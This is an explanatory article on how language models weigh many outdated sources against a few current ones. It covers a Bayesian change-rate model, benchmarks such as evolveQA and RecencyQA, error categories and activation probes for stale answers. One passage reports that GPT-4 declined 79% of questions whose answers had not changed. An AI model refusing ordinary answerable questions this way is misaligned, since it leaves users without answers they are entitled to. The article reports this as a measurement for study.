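# How language models weigh many outdated sources against a few current ones when facts have changed

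## What a changed fact is, and how much old reports should count against a new one

A large language model generates text after training on a very large collection of writing. Most of what it can state about the world comes from that collection, and some of it stops being true. Suppose A was mayor of a town for many years and B took over in 2025. Newspapers, directories and council minutes named A as mayor thousands of times before the change, and only a handful of pages have named B since. A model that learned mostly from the older text may still name A in 2026, sometimes even when the user pastes in a current page that names B.

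The mayor's identity is a *changed fact*, meaning a statement that was true until a known date, when another replaced it. "A" is now an *outdated answer*, meaning one that was correct before the change but is wrong for the date the question is about. "A" is still the right answer to a question about 2023, so it is not outdated for that question.

A model should not always go with the newest page, because a single new page can contain a mistake or a hoax, and for many facts the old consensus is more likely to be right. Before testing any system, it therefore helps to work out what a careful reader should conclude from the same evidence.

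### Memory, context and the conflicts between them

*Parametric memory* is what a model can state from its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), with no documents supplied. It ends at the *training cutoff*, the date beyond which the training data cover little or nothing. The *context* is the text the model is given when it answers: instructions, question, retrieved passages and notes. Many systems use *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which software searches a document store and adds the passages it finds to the context before the model answers.

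A question about the mayor therefore involves several dates. *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) distinguishes the date of the model's training data, the date of the documents it can search and the date of the query. A model with a 2024 cutoff might search a 2021 copy of Wikipedia to answer a question in 2026. Updating the model's weights would not make that copy of Wikipedia more current.

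When old and new text meet, contradictions follow. The usual classification comes from a survey by Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, and recent work such as *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) still uses it:

- In a *context-memory conflict*, a supplied passage contradicts what the model learned in training. The pasted page names B and the weights favour A. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) lists updated information as a prevalent cause.
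- In an *inter-context conflict*, two or more supplied passages contradict each other, as when a search returns nine old pages and one new one.
- In an *intra-memory conflict*, the weights hold two incompatible answers, and the wording of the question decides which appears. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) attributes this mainly to contradictions in the training data, and counts only two notable earlier studies of it.

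Under any of these labels, either side may be wrong. A page that contradicts the weights may be newer than they are, or it may be false. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026), which tests models on 5,781 examples of clashing passages, puts temporal conflict and misinformation in separate categories for this reason. Xu and colleagues likewise give two causes of context-memory conflict, facts that have changed since training and polluted sources, and they associate pollution particularly with facts that do not vary over time. So the kind of fact is a clue to the cause of a conflict. The *mutability* of a kind of fact is how likely it is to change, which is high for a footballer's club and near zero for a birthplace.

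A few more terms are used in diagnosis and repair. A *date cue* is a phrase that places a question in time, such as "as of March 2026". *Supersession* is the relation between a document and the later one that formally replaces or overrides it. *Knowledge editing* changes a few of a model's weights, without retraining the model, so that it states a new fact. An *unchanged control* is a comparable fact that did not change. Testers ask about it to see whether a remedy causes new errors.

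### What goes wrong with a head count

The simplest way to weigh many sources against one is to count them, and under the right conditions counting is correct. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava proved a version of this for databases in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009). Suppose the fact doesn't change, the sources are independent and equally accurate, and an error is equally likely to produce any of $n$ possible false values. Then the value that the most sources report is the most probable one, as long as each source's error rate is below $n/(n+1)$. With five possible false values the limit is 83%, so counting can work even when each source is usually wrong.

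The mayor example fails to meet both important conditions. One problem is that sources copy each other. The same paper gives an invented example in which five sources list the employers of five researchers. Two of the sources copy from a third, with errors, and a simple vote gets three researchers wrong even though one source has everything right. Language models that learn from copied text have a related problem. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) ran small models through successive generations in a world of 2,000 fictional people, each living in one of 50 cities. Once the facts started to change, accuracy fell and outdated answers became more common under every training design and every share of fresh text.

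The static-fact condition also fails, even for careful sources. In a companion paper, *Truth Discovery and Copying Detection in a Dynamic World*, Dong's group collected weekly restaurant listings for Manhattan from 12 websites between January and March 2009 and confirmed by telephone that 280 of the restaurants had closed. They scored each site for coverage (how many changes it captured), exactness (how rarely it made a wrong update) and freshness (how quickly it captured a change). One site, TasteSpace, had an exactness of 0.97 and a freshness of 0.30, and still listed 123 of the closed restaurants. Google Maps listed 228. A single accuracy score would not distinguish TasteSpace from sites that make things up, even though nearly all its entries were correct when they were posted.

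People also fall back on counting sources. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, ran unambiguous questions through Google Search and found that about 25% returned passages supporting different answers. Their annotators most often justified their choice of answer by saying that more passages supported it, and relatively few cited a passage's date. Counting may well have been sensible there, since many such questions concern fixed facts, such as an album's release date, but it would be a bad habit for facts that change, such as who is mayor.

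### The change-rate model

A better standard treats the fact as a state that can change. Suppose:

1. The office changes hands at a constant rate of $h$ per year. The chance that it has not changed after $t$ years is then $e^{-ht}$.
2. If A has gone, there are $k$ equally likely successors, of whom B is one.
3. A source names the person in office at the time of writing with probability 0.95, and each wrong candidate with probability 0.01.

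The evidence is ten reports from 2024 naming A and one report from 2026 naming B. Take $h = 0.2$, which corresponds to an average tenure of five years, and $k = 5$. (The reliabilities are consistent: 0.95 plus five times 0.01 makes 1.)

Ten agreeing reports make it practically certain that A was mayor in 2024. Two years on, before anyone looks at the new report, the chance that A is still there is $e^{-0.4} = 0.670$. That leaves 0.330 for the successors, or 0.066 each. The new report then enters by Bayes' rule:

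$$P(B) = \frac{0.066 \times 0.95}{0.066 \times 0.95 + 0.934 \times 0.01} \approx 0.87$$

A keeps about 0.09 and the other four candidates share the remaining 0.04.

Adding ten more reports from 2024 that all name A leaves the probability that B is mayor at 0.87. The extra reports are evidence only about who was mayor in 2024, which was no longer in doubt. Nothing written in 2024 depended on whether A would leave in 2025. With no old reports and all six candidates equally likely, B's probability is 0.95. One old report lowers it to 0.88 and a second to 0.87, where it stays however many more are added, so the first report causes nearly all of the drop.

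A head count instead treats each of the eleven reports as independent evidence about *today*. Each of the ten reports naming A then favours A over B by 95 to 1, and the single report naming B cancels one of them. That leaves odds of $95^9$, or roughly $6 \times 10^{17}$, to 1 in favour of A. Both calculations use the same reports and the same reliabilities, and differ only in whether they treat a 2024 report as evidence about 2024 or about 2026.

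The 0.87 depends only moderately on the numbers assumed. Halving the rate to 0.1 gives 0.78, and doubling it to 0.4 gives 0.92. Allowing A to leave and then return within the two years still gives 0.87. Fifty possible successors instead of five would give 0.86, provided that the new source's errors also spread over fifty wrong names.

The constant rate is a cruder assumption. Mayors mostly leave at elections, so the real chance of change is low for years and then jumps. If an election is known to have fallen between the two dates, the incumbent's chance of staying in office after it is a better estimate than $e^{-ht}$. Zhang and Choi acknowledge a similar limitation in their method, which ignores when an answer became true, and they suggest modelling facts that change at regular intervals as future work.

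The ceiling on old evidence is not a quirk of this example. Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, derived the optimal rule for a hidden state that switches between two alternatives with probability $H$ at each step. Write $L$ for the logarithm of the odds after the old evidence. What carries over to the next step, before any new observation, is

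$$\psi(L,H) = L + \log\left[\tfrac{1-H}{H} + e^{-L}\right] - \log\left[\tfrac{1-H}{H} + e^{L}\right]$$

If $H = 0$, the last two terms cancel and the rule reduces to plain accumulation, which is the head count again. If $H = 0.5$, the past is irrelevant. For $H$ between these values, $\psi$ levels off at $\log[(1-H)/H]$ as $L$ grows, however much old evidence arrives. If A and B were the only possible mayors, $H$ over the two years would be 0.33, and no amount of 2024 evidence could put A ahead by more than 2 to 1. With five possible successors, the limit is about 10 to 1 for A over any one of them, and a new report worth 95 to 1 outweighs the old evidence in either case.

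Glaze and colleagues also tested whether people can do this. In one task, participants judged which of two sources had produced a dot on a screen, while the source switched at rates that varied between blocks of trials. For 43 of the 48 participants, a version of the rule with a separate switching rate for each block fitted their choices better than one that ignored the changes in rate. The rates implied by their choices tracked the true rates imperfectly, with a correlation of 0.72. This suggests that people can approach the standard, though it is demanding.

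Two models look similar but behave differently. The first is for quantities that do not change, such as the bias of a coin. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) uses the textbook Bayesian reference for this case, in which the old content retains a share $(w_0+n)/(w_0+n+m)$ of its influence after $n$ old observations and $m$ new ones, with a prior worth $w_0$ observations. If $w_0$ is 2, the old content retains 92% after ten old records and one new one, and 96% after twenty old records and one new one. Extra old records rightly count here because every flip is evidence about the same coin.

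The other fades old evidence gradually. *The Silent Scholar Problem* (2025) proposes a "forgetting factor" for software agents that track whether propositions are true, which makes each observation lose weight exponentially with age. This resembles the change-rate model and may approximate it fairly well when observations arrive steadily, but it goes wrong when many old reports share a date. If the factor reduces each 2024 report to 0.67 of its original weight, ten of them still add up to 6.7 against 1 for the new report, and twenty add up to 13.4. The discount has to apply to the conclusion drawn from the old reports, not to each report separately. The same is true for search systems that mark down each passage by its age.

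### When the old side should win

Suppose the question is about a birthplace. A hundred old sources give town A and one new page gives town B. A birthplace cannot change, so B can only be right if the old consensus was wrong all along. Put that chance at 0.002 and spread it over five alternatives, which makes 0.0004 for B. With the same new source as before,

$$P(B) = \frac{0.0004 \times 0.95}{0.0004 \times 0.95 + 0.9996 \times 0.01} \approx 0.04$$

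and A keeps 0.96. Even if B were the only serious rival, so that the whole 0.002 belonged to it, B would reach only 0.16. A system that switched to the newest page here would be making an error, and a remedy for outdated answers that taught it to do so would have made it worse.

B overtakes A at quite a low rate of change. With a two-year gap and a source worth 95 to 1, it does so once $h$ exceeds about 0.026 per year, or when a fact lasts less than about 39 years on average. Most offices, rules and prices change faster than that, and most biography and geography changes more slowly. Province boundaries could fall into either group, depending on the country.

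The quality of the new source matters just as much. For the mayor, B overtakes A only if the new page is at least ten times as likely to name B when B is mayor as when B is not. A scraped directory that names the right person half the time and each wrong one a tenth of the time has a ratio of only 5 to 1. A then remains more probable, at 0.53 to B's 0.26, and the right response is probably to find a better source. *Same Answer, Different Future* treats doubt about a source similarly. If a source states that a coin lands heads with probability $s$, and the source is right with probability $r$ and otherwise uninformative, the prediction before any flips is $rs + (1-r)/2$, which gets closer to even odds as $r$ falls.

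New sources can corroborate each other only if they are independent. A second 2026 report naming B, from someone who checked separately, raises the probability of B from 0.87 to above 0.99, while a page copied from the first report adds nothing. By contrast, once the 2024 answer is secure, extra old reports add nothing even if they are independent.

Finally, the question may be about the past. If a model is asked who was mayor in 2024, it should answer A, and all ten old reports count directly because they describe that year. Designers can easily overlook this when they build a system to favour recent documents.

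### How often answers change

Zhang and Choi's data provide a rough value for the model's $h$. They compared the correct answers to 322 time-dependent questions in 2018 and 2021, and found that 157 had changed. The other 165 stayed the same over the three years, which implies a rate of change of about 0.22 per year, close to the 0.2 assumed for the mayor. The set deliberately includes questions whose answers change, so this rate applies to volatile facts, not to facts in general.

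Their method is also the published one closest to the change-rate model. They trained a separate system to predict how long a fact will last, then multiplied the question-answering model's confidence by the predicted chance that the fact had not changed since training. For a model called T5 answering from memory, this cut the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy from 0.265 to 0.131. Knowing exactly which answers had changed would have brought it to 0.116. The adjustment lowers the confidence in A but cannot supply B's name.

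A cruder option is to decline whenever an answer might have changed. GPT-4 did something like this when Zhang and Choi tested it in 2023, declining to answer 95% of the questions whose answers had changed, but also 79% of those whose answers had not.

There is some evidence that even fairly old language models distinguish mutable facts from unchanging ones. *MuLan* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) tested six models of about 7 billion parameters on 35 types of fact, 13 of them mutable. Llama 2 gave the first word-piece of its answers an average probability of 0.28 for mutable facts, against 0.55 for unchanging facts with one correct answer. Part of that gap could arise because a mutable fact has had several correct answers over the years. As a check, *MuLan* also included unchanging facts that have several correct answers at once, such as a country's neighbours, and the average for those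 was 0.41.

They also trained simple classifiers to predict from the models' internal representations whether a fact is mutable. These classifiers were 74% to 89% accurate on types of fact absent from their training, compared with 60% to 64% for classifiers that saw only the words of the question template. When a prompt asked the models to imagine a new answer, four of the six adopted it most often for mutable facts. The chat version of Llama 2 adopted it 53% of the time for mutable facts and 40% of the time for unchanging facts with one answer. The original LLaMA showed the opposite pattern, at 59% for mutable facts and 72% for unchanging ones. Under the change-rate model, language models should behave as the four did, but asking a model to imagine an answer is a weaker test than giving it a page presented as true.

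Facts that can change do so at different rates. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* tests 12 models on a two-way split between "evergreen" and mutable questions, which would put questions about the mayor and the day's exchange rate in the same class. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) makes finer distinctions with RecencyQA, a set of 4,031 questions sorted into twelve classes by how soon the answer should change, from "within an hour" to "never". For example, the answer to who is president of the United States changes every few years, while the chemical symbol for gold stays the same.

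Repeating the mayor calculation for some of these classes shows how much the result depends on the class. The average lifetimes below are illustrative, and the new source and the two-year gap are the same as before.

| Expected time until the answer changes | Assumed average life | Chance the old answer has not changed after 2 years | Probability of B after one new report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a month | 1 month | almost 0 | 0.96 |
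| Within a year | 1 year | 0.14 | 0.95 |
| Within a few years | 5 years | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| After many years | 30 years | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| Never | none (0.002 chance of an old error) | 0.998 | 0.04 |

The labels in RecencyQA come mostly from a language model. Piryani and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 to classify each question 13 times and took the most common class. Graduate students then labelled 240 of the questions, with three students on each. Their majority choice matched the dataset's class 76% of the time, or 81% if a neighbouring class also counted as a match. The labels are therefore somewhat noisy, and a perfect score on the benchmark would not mean much.

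Six open-weight models did poorly at matching those labels exactly. With no examples in the prompt, they scored between 29% and 40%. Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters had the best result from any prompt, at 52%, which rose to 79% when neighbouring classes counted as correct. The strongest systems of late 2026 are well ahead of all six models and may do better.

Near misses may do more harm than they seem to. In the table, mistaking "within a year" for "within a few years" moves B from 0.95 to 0.87, which is unlikely to change any decision. Mistaking "after many years" for "never" moves it from 0.55 to 0.04. A model can be vague about volatile facts with little harm, but it needs to distinguish permanent facts from those that change slowly.

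The value of $h$ can also change. The leader of the Olympic medal table can change by the hour during the Games but does not change between them. Piryani and colleagues classed 1,121 of their questions as having a rate that depends on circumstances. For each of these questions, they gave Gemma 3 two short descriptions of the situation that called for different classes. With worked examples in the prompt, it was right 47% of the time on one description and 45% on the other, but right on both only 14.8% of the time. If its successes on the two had been independent, it would have been right on both about 21% of the time. The most likely explanation is that Gemma often settles on one class for a question and keeps it when the circumstances change.

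## Testing whether a wrong answer is outdated or merely unknown

A model that gives the wrong name for a town's mayor may have learned the names of both the previous and current mayors but given the previous one. It may have learned only the previous mayor's name, or it may have learned nothing about the town and produced a name anyway. An ordinary accuracy score counts all three cases as the same error. A tester needs to tell them apart to choose a remedy, because adding a date to the question can help only if the model has learned the current mayor's name.

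Early benchmarks recorded too little to show whether a wrong answer was outdated or the model simply didn't know the fact. TimeQA (2021) has about 20,000 questions per version, built from the public database Wikidata, and each question states the time it is about. FreshQA (2024) has 600 handwritten questions, and its maintainers update the answers regularly. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) compared ten earlier resources of this kind and found only two that clearly both score the old answer as outdated and include control questions about facts that haven't changed.

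### Timelines, question dates and controls

To tell whether a wrong answer is outdated, a tester needs a timeline for each fact that lists every holder with start and end dates. A record of only the current holder shows that a former holder's name is wrong, but not that it used to be right. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, took 1,342 such timelines from Wikidata, covering heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organisations and company owners. They wrote 3,511 questions about particular years between 2010 and 2026. They left out years in which the holder changed partway through, because a question about such a year has two right answers.

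Public databases need checking too. Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2025) found in *EvolveBench* that Wikidata's records of footballers' clubs became muddled when players went on loan, and corrected the records using a sports statistics site.

Each question also needs an explicit date. Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026), in *Time Present and Time Past*, wrote 3,050 questions about 644 Bangladeshi customs documents issued between 1969 and 2025. In that collection, a question such as "What is the duty on this item?" has no single answer without a date. The best of nine recent models averaged 68.5% across task types.

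Some of the questions should be about the past, because otherwise a model that always gives the newest name would get a perfect score. Zhu and colleagues tested this by asking about a past date and adding a paragraph that described the current holder. GPT-4o gave the right historical answer 57% of the time. Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters did so 27% of the time, and in 64% of cases it repeated the current name from the paragraph. They also asked each question in three wordings and averaged the scores, which is a sensible precaution against intra-memory conflicts, where a model gives different answers to the same question depending on the wording.

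The unchanged facts used as controls should come from the same sources as the changed facts, and they should be facts that could have changed. Birthplaces, for example, are a poor control for mayors because they can't change. The classes that Piryani and colleagues use for how often answers change could help, since a tester can pair an office that changed hands with one in the same class that did not.

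The choice of topic also affects the mix of errors. Across the models that Zhu and colleagues compared by topic, the average score was about 80 out of 100 for heads of state and 26 for organisations. A test built on organisations will therefore turn up many answers that are unknown rather than outdated.

### Five kinds of answer

A program can sort the answers using a timeline and the model's training cutoff. Elbadry and colleagues use five main categories. The examples come from Llama 2, whose cutoff they take to be September 2022.

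| Label | Has the fact changed since the cutoff? | What the model gives | Example (right answer in brackets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | The right holder | Head of the Bank of England in 2014: Carney |
| Anachronism | No | Someone whose term had ended before the cutoff | Owner of Dynabook in 2020: Toshiba (Sharp) |
| Stale-recall | Yes | Someone whose term had ended before the cutoff | Coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026: Tuchel (Luis Enrique) |
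| Obsolete-current | Yes | The holder at the cutoff, whom someone has since replaced | Governor of Pennsylvania in 2024: Wolf (Shapiro) |
| Confabulation | Yes | A name that appears nowhere in the timeline | Coach of NK Lokomotiva in 2026: Bilić (Jelavić) |

These categories need different remedies. "Wolf" was the best answer that Llama 2's training data allowed, so only newer information can correct it. Sharp already owned Dynabook before the cutoff, so the right answer may be in the weights, and a better question might produce it. "Tuchel" combines both problems, because even if a better question produced the name of the coach at the time of the cutoff, that name would also be out of date.

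Elbadry and colleagues tested six small models, with up to 9 billion parameters. In each model, most errors on facts that had changed since the cutoff were confabulations (52% to 86%) rather than outdated answers. About half of the outdated answers (48% to 59%) named someone who had already left by the cutoff. More recent training data might not fix those, because the models had missed a change that their existing data could have covered. These figures are approximate because the matching program sometimes accepts a surname alone.

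### Free answers and multiple choice

The form of the question can greatly change the result. The clearest evidence comes from evolveQA, a benchmark that Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2025) describe in *When Facts Change*. They built it from dated announcements by the cloud-computing services Amazon AWS and Microsoft Azure, and from World Health Organization (WHO) reports on disease outbreaks. One question is how many AWS regions support a search service called Kendra, and the answer was 4, then 5, then 7 in successive announcements.

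The answer key is adjusted to each model's training cutoff, so the "current" answer is the latest one published before that date. A change after the cutoff therefore can't explain an outdated answer. The controls are about 1,200 questions about unchanged facts from the same sources.

| Source | Changed-fact questions | Free-answer accuracy, changed facts | Free-answer accuracy, controls | Outdated free answers | Multiple-choice accuracy, changed facts |
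|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 550 | 12–30% | 19–55% | 37–55% | 53–68% |
| Azure | 203 | 14–29% | 15–50% | 31–50% | 55–76% |
| WHO | 169 | 24–51% | 32–71% | 23–45% | 63–76% |

The ranges cover twelve models released in 2024 and 2025. Compared with its accuracy on the controls, each model's free-answer accuracy on changed facts was 6 to 26 percentage points lower for AWS, 8 to 31 points lower for WHO, and up to 27 points lower for Azure. These gaps show how much the changes hurt accuracy better than the raw error rates do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, got 73% of the changed AWS facts wrong, but also 54% of the AWS controls.

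A model can score about the same on changed facts and controls without being up to date. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 18% on changed Azure facts and 17% on the controls, probably because it had learned so few facts of either kind.

Models do much better on multiple choice. When a model had given an outdated answer to an open-ended question, Nakshatri and colleagues tested it again with the current answer as an option. On average, the models then picked the current answer 45% of the time for AWS, 41% for Azure and 32% for WHO. The researchers conclude that the models had stored the newer fact but failed to recall it.

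That is plausible, but guessing could account for much of the result. Suppose each question had four options, and a model without the new fact guessed evenly among them. An observed rate of $r$ would then imply that the model recognised the answer in $(r - 0.25)/0.75$ of cases, which gives 27%, 22% and 10% for the three sources. This correction may go too far, because a model that has learned only the old answer would tend to choose it rather than guess. Either way, a correct choice from a list is weak evidence that the model knows that particular fact.

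If a tester uses multiple choice, the old answer should be among the options. GPT-4.1-mini scored 48% on AWS questions that included it, compared with 63% on all AWS questions. Yes-or-no questions need to come in pairs, one about a true statement and one about a false statement. In the controls, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters agreed with 81% of the true statements and 63% of the false ones.

Open-ended questions are the better main test for most purposes, because users rarely supply a list of options. Asking the same question again with a date later than the change then shows whether the model can produce the newer fact without being told it. Nakshatri and colleagues tried a date hint and saw little benefit, but they chose dates at random from before each model's cutoff, and some of these may have preceded the latest change. Naming the exact service and feature helped more, with gains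 of up to 11 points, so some of the apparent failures may have come from vague questions.

### Scoring answers

A good scorer should have separate labels for current, outdated, both, other and declined. The "both" label is for answers that contain the old and new names, which can be right or wrong. "A was mayor until 2025, when B took over" is correct, while "B won the election, but A is still mayor" is outdated, and a program that only searches for B's name would accept either answer. Phan and Nguyen count an answer as strictly correct only if it gives the new name alone, and they sort mixed answers by which name comes first. In a sample they read themselves, about a third of the answers that began with the old name favoured the new one. Asking the model for just a name avoids most of these cases, and a person can read the rest.

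Refusals need their own label because declining to answer is sometimes right. Zhu and colleagues asked models who would hold various positions in 2050. GPT-4o answered "unknown" 99% of the time, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 did so 2% of the time. A model that almost never declines will produce more "other" answers when it lacks a fact.

Many testers now use another language model to score answers. Nakshatri and colleagues gave their scoring model the current answer and the earlier ones, and its scores matched those of human readers on about 96% of a sample. In 2.7% of cases, it confused outdated answers with answers that had never been right.

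A single score can also hide whether a wrong answer is outdated or merely unknown. Sobhani and colleagues give zero to an answer with the wrong effective date, even if its content is right, which is a reasonable way to be strict about time. But when a question has one relevant date, an answer with the right date and the wrong content still earns half a mark. For diagnosis, it's better to record date and content separately.

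### When the answer key is out of date

The answer key can also become outdated. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared the official answers to time-sensitive questions in five popular factuality benchmarks with answers retrieved from the web in July 2025. The official answer no longer matched for 24% of the time-sensitive questions in Natural Questions, 28% in SelfAware, 37% in both TruthfulQA and TriviaQA, and 64% in BoolQ. SelfAware, for example, still gave China as the most populous country, although India has overtaken it.

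Models lose marks for giving current answers when a benchmark's official answers are outdated. If 24% of the official answers to a set of questions are outdated, a fully up-to-date model can score at most 76% on that set, while a model whose knowledge stopped when the benchmark came out could score 100%. Jiang and colleagues found that Llama 2 was marked wrong for giving the current answer on 9% to 15% of time-sensitive questions, and GPT-4o-mini on 17% to 24%.

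The exact numbers may be off, because a manual check found that the retrieval system was right about 90% of the time, so some of the mismatches are its own errors. The BoolQ figure is particularly suspicious. BoolQ's answers are all yes or no, so even random answers would disagree with the key only about half the time.

GPT-4o-mini's rate of wrongly penalised answers may be inflated, because Jiang and colleagues also used that model to extract the "current" answers from the search results. A model can only be wrongly penalised where the official answer is outdated, which caps the rate for Natural Questions at 24.19%. GPT-4o-mini's rate was 24.06%, which would mean that it gave the current answer in practically every such case. The general conclusion doesn't depend on this result, since the other seven models also lost marks for current answers on every benchmark.

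Old passages in a benchmark can also pull a model toward outdated answers. When Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters answered BoolQ questions without the passages that come with them, it matched the current facts 2.7 points more often than it matched the official answers. With the passages, it matched the current facts 12.2 points less often than the official answers.

The answers in a private test set also go out of date. At the rate of change implied by Zhang and Choi's data, about a fifth of the answers to volatile questions would be wrong after one year, so the tester should recheck the answer key before each run.

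### A worked example

Suppose a tester asks a model about 200 facts that have changed, without giving a date. The model gives 90 current answers, 80 outdated ones and 30 others. The tester then repeats the 80 questions that got outdated answers, adding "as of March 2026" to the front of each, and gets the current answer for 50 of them.

- **45% accuracy (90 of 200).** This shows that there is a problem, but it doesn't help anyone choose a remedy.
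- **73% of the errors are outdated (80 of 110).** The model mostly has learned something about these facts, and what it gives is old.
- **A date recovers 63% of the outdated answers (50 of 80).** The new fact is probably in the weights, and putting the date in the question is a cheap remedy to try.
- **60 facts remain (30 outdated and 30 other).** The date did not help with the 30 outdated ones, and has little to work with where the model seems to know neither answer. These need a current document or an updated model.

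If the 90 answers that were already right stay right with the date cue, accuracy rises to 140 out of 200, or 70%. The tester has to check this by running all 200 questions with the cue.

Some of the 50 recoveries may also have nothing to do with the date. If rewording the questions without a date produces current answers for 10 of the 80, the date itself probably accounts for closer to 40. Because of sampling error, a recovery rate of 63% across 80 independent facts is compatible with a true rate of about 52% to 72%, and the range is wider if many of the facts changed in a single event.

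Another check is to compare the date of each change with the training cutoff. If most of the 30 unrecovered facts changed after the cutoff, no wording of the question will reliably produce the current answers. If many of the 50 recovered facts changed after it, either the stated cutoff is wrong or the question reveals the answer.

The controls can reverse the decision. Suppose the model gets 180 of 200 unchanged controls right without the date and 174 with it. The date then gains 25 points on changed facts and costs 3 points on unchanged ones. If a share $q$ of users' real questions concern changed facts, the net gain in points is

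$$25q - 3(1-q)$$

which is positive only when $q$ is above about 11%. If only one question in twenty concerns a changed fact, adding the date to every question would make the system slightly worse overall, even though it looks excellent on the test.

### Finding outdated answers without a key

Once a system is in use, nobody has the right answers to compare its answers with. Checking only the answers the model is least confident about misses many outdated ones, because the model is often confident in those. When Elbadry and colleagues flagged answers whose uncertainty was above a fixed threshold, they missed 55% of the stale-recall answers. In 31% of the stale-recall cases, the model was more confident than it was in a typical correct answer.

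They therefore trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on each model's internal activations at the start of its answer to predict whether the fact had changed since the cutoff. They kept all questions about the same fact in the same set, either training or test. They also used only questions about years after the cutoff, because otherwise the probe could do well from the year in the question alone.

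Each method is scored by how likely it is to rank a changed fact above an unchanged one, where 0.5 is chance. The probe scored between 0.80 and 0.93 on the six models, while eleven methods based on uncertainty, consistency or correctness averaged between 0.49 and 0.56. A separate probe distinguished outdated answers from invented ones with scores of 0.89 to 0.99, so the activations contain this information even when the wording of the answer gives no sign of it.

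When a fact changed after the model's training, the probe is probably detecting signs that a change was likely, plus some traces of later text if the stated cutoff is too early. Elbadry and colleagues tested a version of this explanation using only how often each post had changed hands before the cutoff, with the same exponential formula as the change-rate model. This method scored 0.71 on the facts with at least one earlier change, better than any of the confidence-based methods. The probe scored 0.91 on the same questions, so it uses more than the past rate of change.

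In another test, two models answered identical questions about facts that had changed between their cutoffs. The model with the earlier cutoff nearly always got the higher probe score (a probability of 0.975 to 0.998). Each model has its own probe, though, so part of the difference could come from one probe giving higher scores in general.

In a simulation that allowed lookups for 20% of the questions, choosing them by the probe's score caught 63% of the outdated answers, compared with 49% when choosing by past rate of change and 45% when choosing by the model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer. The simulation assumed that every lookup returned the right answer, which real searches don't always do.

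The probe also needs access to a model's activations, which users of most commercial models don't have. They can still use the past rate of change, which requires only a public record of who held the post and when. The probe's average score fell from 0.88 to 0.82 on kinds of fact absent from its training. It scored 0.78 on the quarter of facts that appear least often near a date in Dolma, a public collection of training text, and 0.95 on the quarter that appear most often.

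## Why outdated facts are stronger in a model's training

The training text is the first place to look for the cause of outdated answers in tests. In *pretraining*, the longest phase of training, a model works through a huge collection of documents and predicts each next word (strictly, word-piece). After every batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the words that actually came next slightly more probable. The algorithm treats a sentence from 2015 the same way as one from 2025 and cannot check whether either is still true.

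### What an undated question asks for

Suppose 8,000 training documents name A as the mayor of a town and 500 name B, all in the same undated wording. Training minimises the average of $-\log$ of the probability that the model gave to the correct next word. If the model gives B a probability of $p$ and A the rest, that average is

$$L(p) = -\frac{8000\log(1-p) + 500\log p}{8500}$$

which is lowest at $p = 500/8500$, or about 6%. Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, derive the general rule: among predictors that ignore the year, the best one gives each answer its share of the text from all years combined.

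Users can see even more one-sided answers. A system that samples from the model's probabilities would name B about once in 17 attempts, but one that always picks the most probable word would never do so. A careful reader of the same documents would be almost certain that B is mayor, as long as a few of the 500 were independent of each other.

More text in the same proportions doesn't help, since 16,000 documents against 1,000 also gives 6%. If the local press produces 800 documents a year about the mayor, A's 8,000 represent ten years in office and B's 500 about seven months. At that rate, B would need to serve for ten years to match A's total. The 6% is a benchmark rather than a forecast, because real text is less uniform and includes phrases such as "former mayor A", which give a model evidence that A has left office.

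Dates in training documents change a model's answer, but only for questions that also contain a date. Suppose a quarter of the documents naming each mayor state the year. Of those dated 2025, 125 name B and 25, from directories that nobody updated, still name A. A model that matched the frequencies for each year would complete "In 2025, the mayor is" with B 83% of the time. Among the undated documents, 6,000 name A and 375 name B, so the model would still answer the undated question with B 6% of the time. If a user asks about 2026 and no training document has that date, the model has to extrapolate from 2025 or rely on the undated documents.

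Zhao and Zhu tested a similar case with 25,000 fictional software tools, each with 25 versions. Some details of a tool, such as its web address, changed between versions. All records of the first 21 versions included the version number, but only half the records of the last four did. A small model trained on these records in random order was right at least 99.9% of the time when the question included the version. When the question left it out, the model gave the latest value only 26% of the time. Labelling all the old text did not keep old values out of the answers to unlabelled questions.

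Asking for the "most recent" answer may not help much either. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) tested two OLMo 2 *base models*, which had been pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions. They gave the models prompts about 18 recurring facts, such as the host of the most recent Summer Olympics. Only 4% of the answers were current as of the end of the training data, while 81% were real but older. The frequency argument predicts this, because people also wrote "the most recent Summer Olympics" in 2012 and 2016, when the phrase correctly referred to earlier Games.

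### How well frequency predicts recall

To test the frequency argument on a real model, researchers need access to its training text. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used OLMo-7B, which was trained on the public Dolma collection. They estimated a fact's frequency by counting the documents that contain both its subject and its answer, such as "France" and "Paris". They then tested the model on 1,197 facts in 12 languages, using copies saved at many points during training.

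At the last checkpoint studied, after about 1.7 trillion tokens (word-pieces), the logarithm of a fact's frequency correlated at 0.93 with the probability of correct recall. Because the scale is logarithmic, going from 10 documents to 100 helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The correlation was weak after 10,000 training steps but had reached 0.95 by step 30,000, less than a tenth of the way through the 400,000 steps studied. English accuracy was about 80% by step 50,000 and barely rose afterwards.

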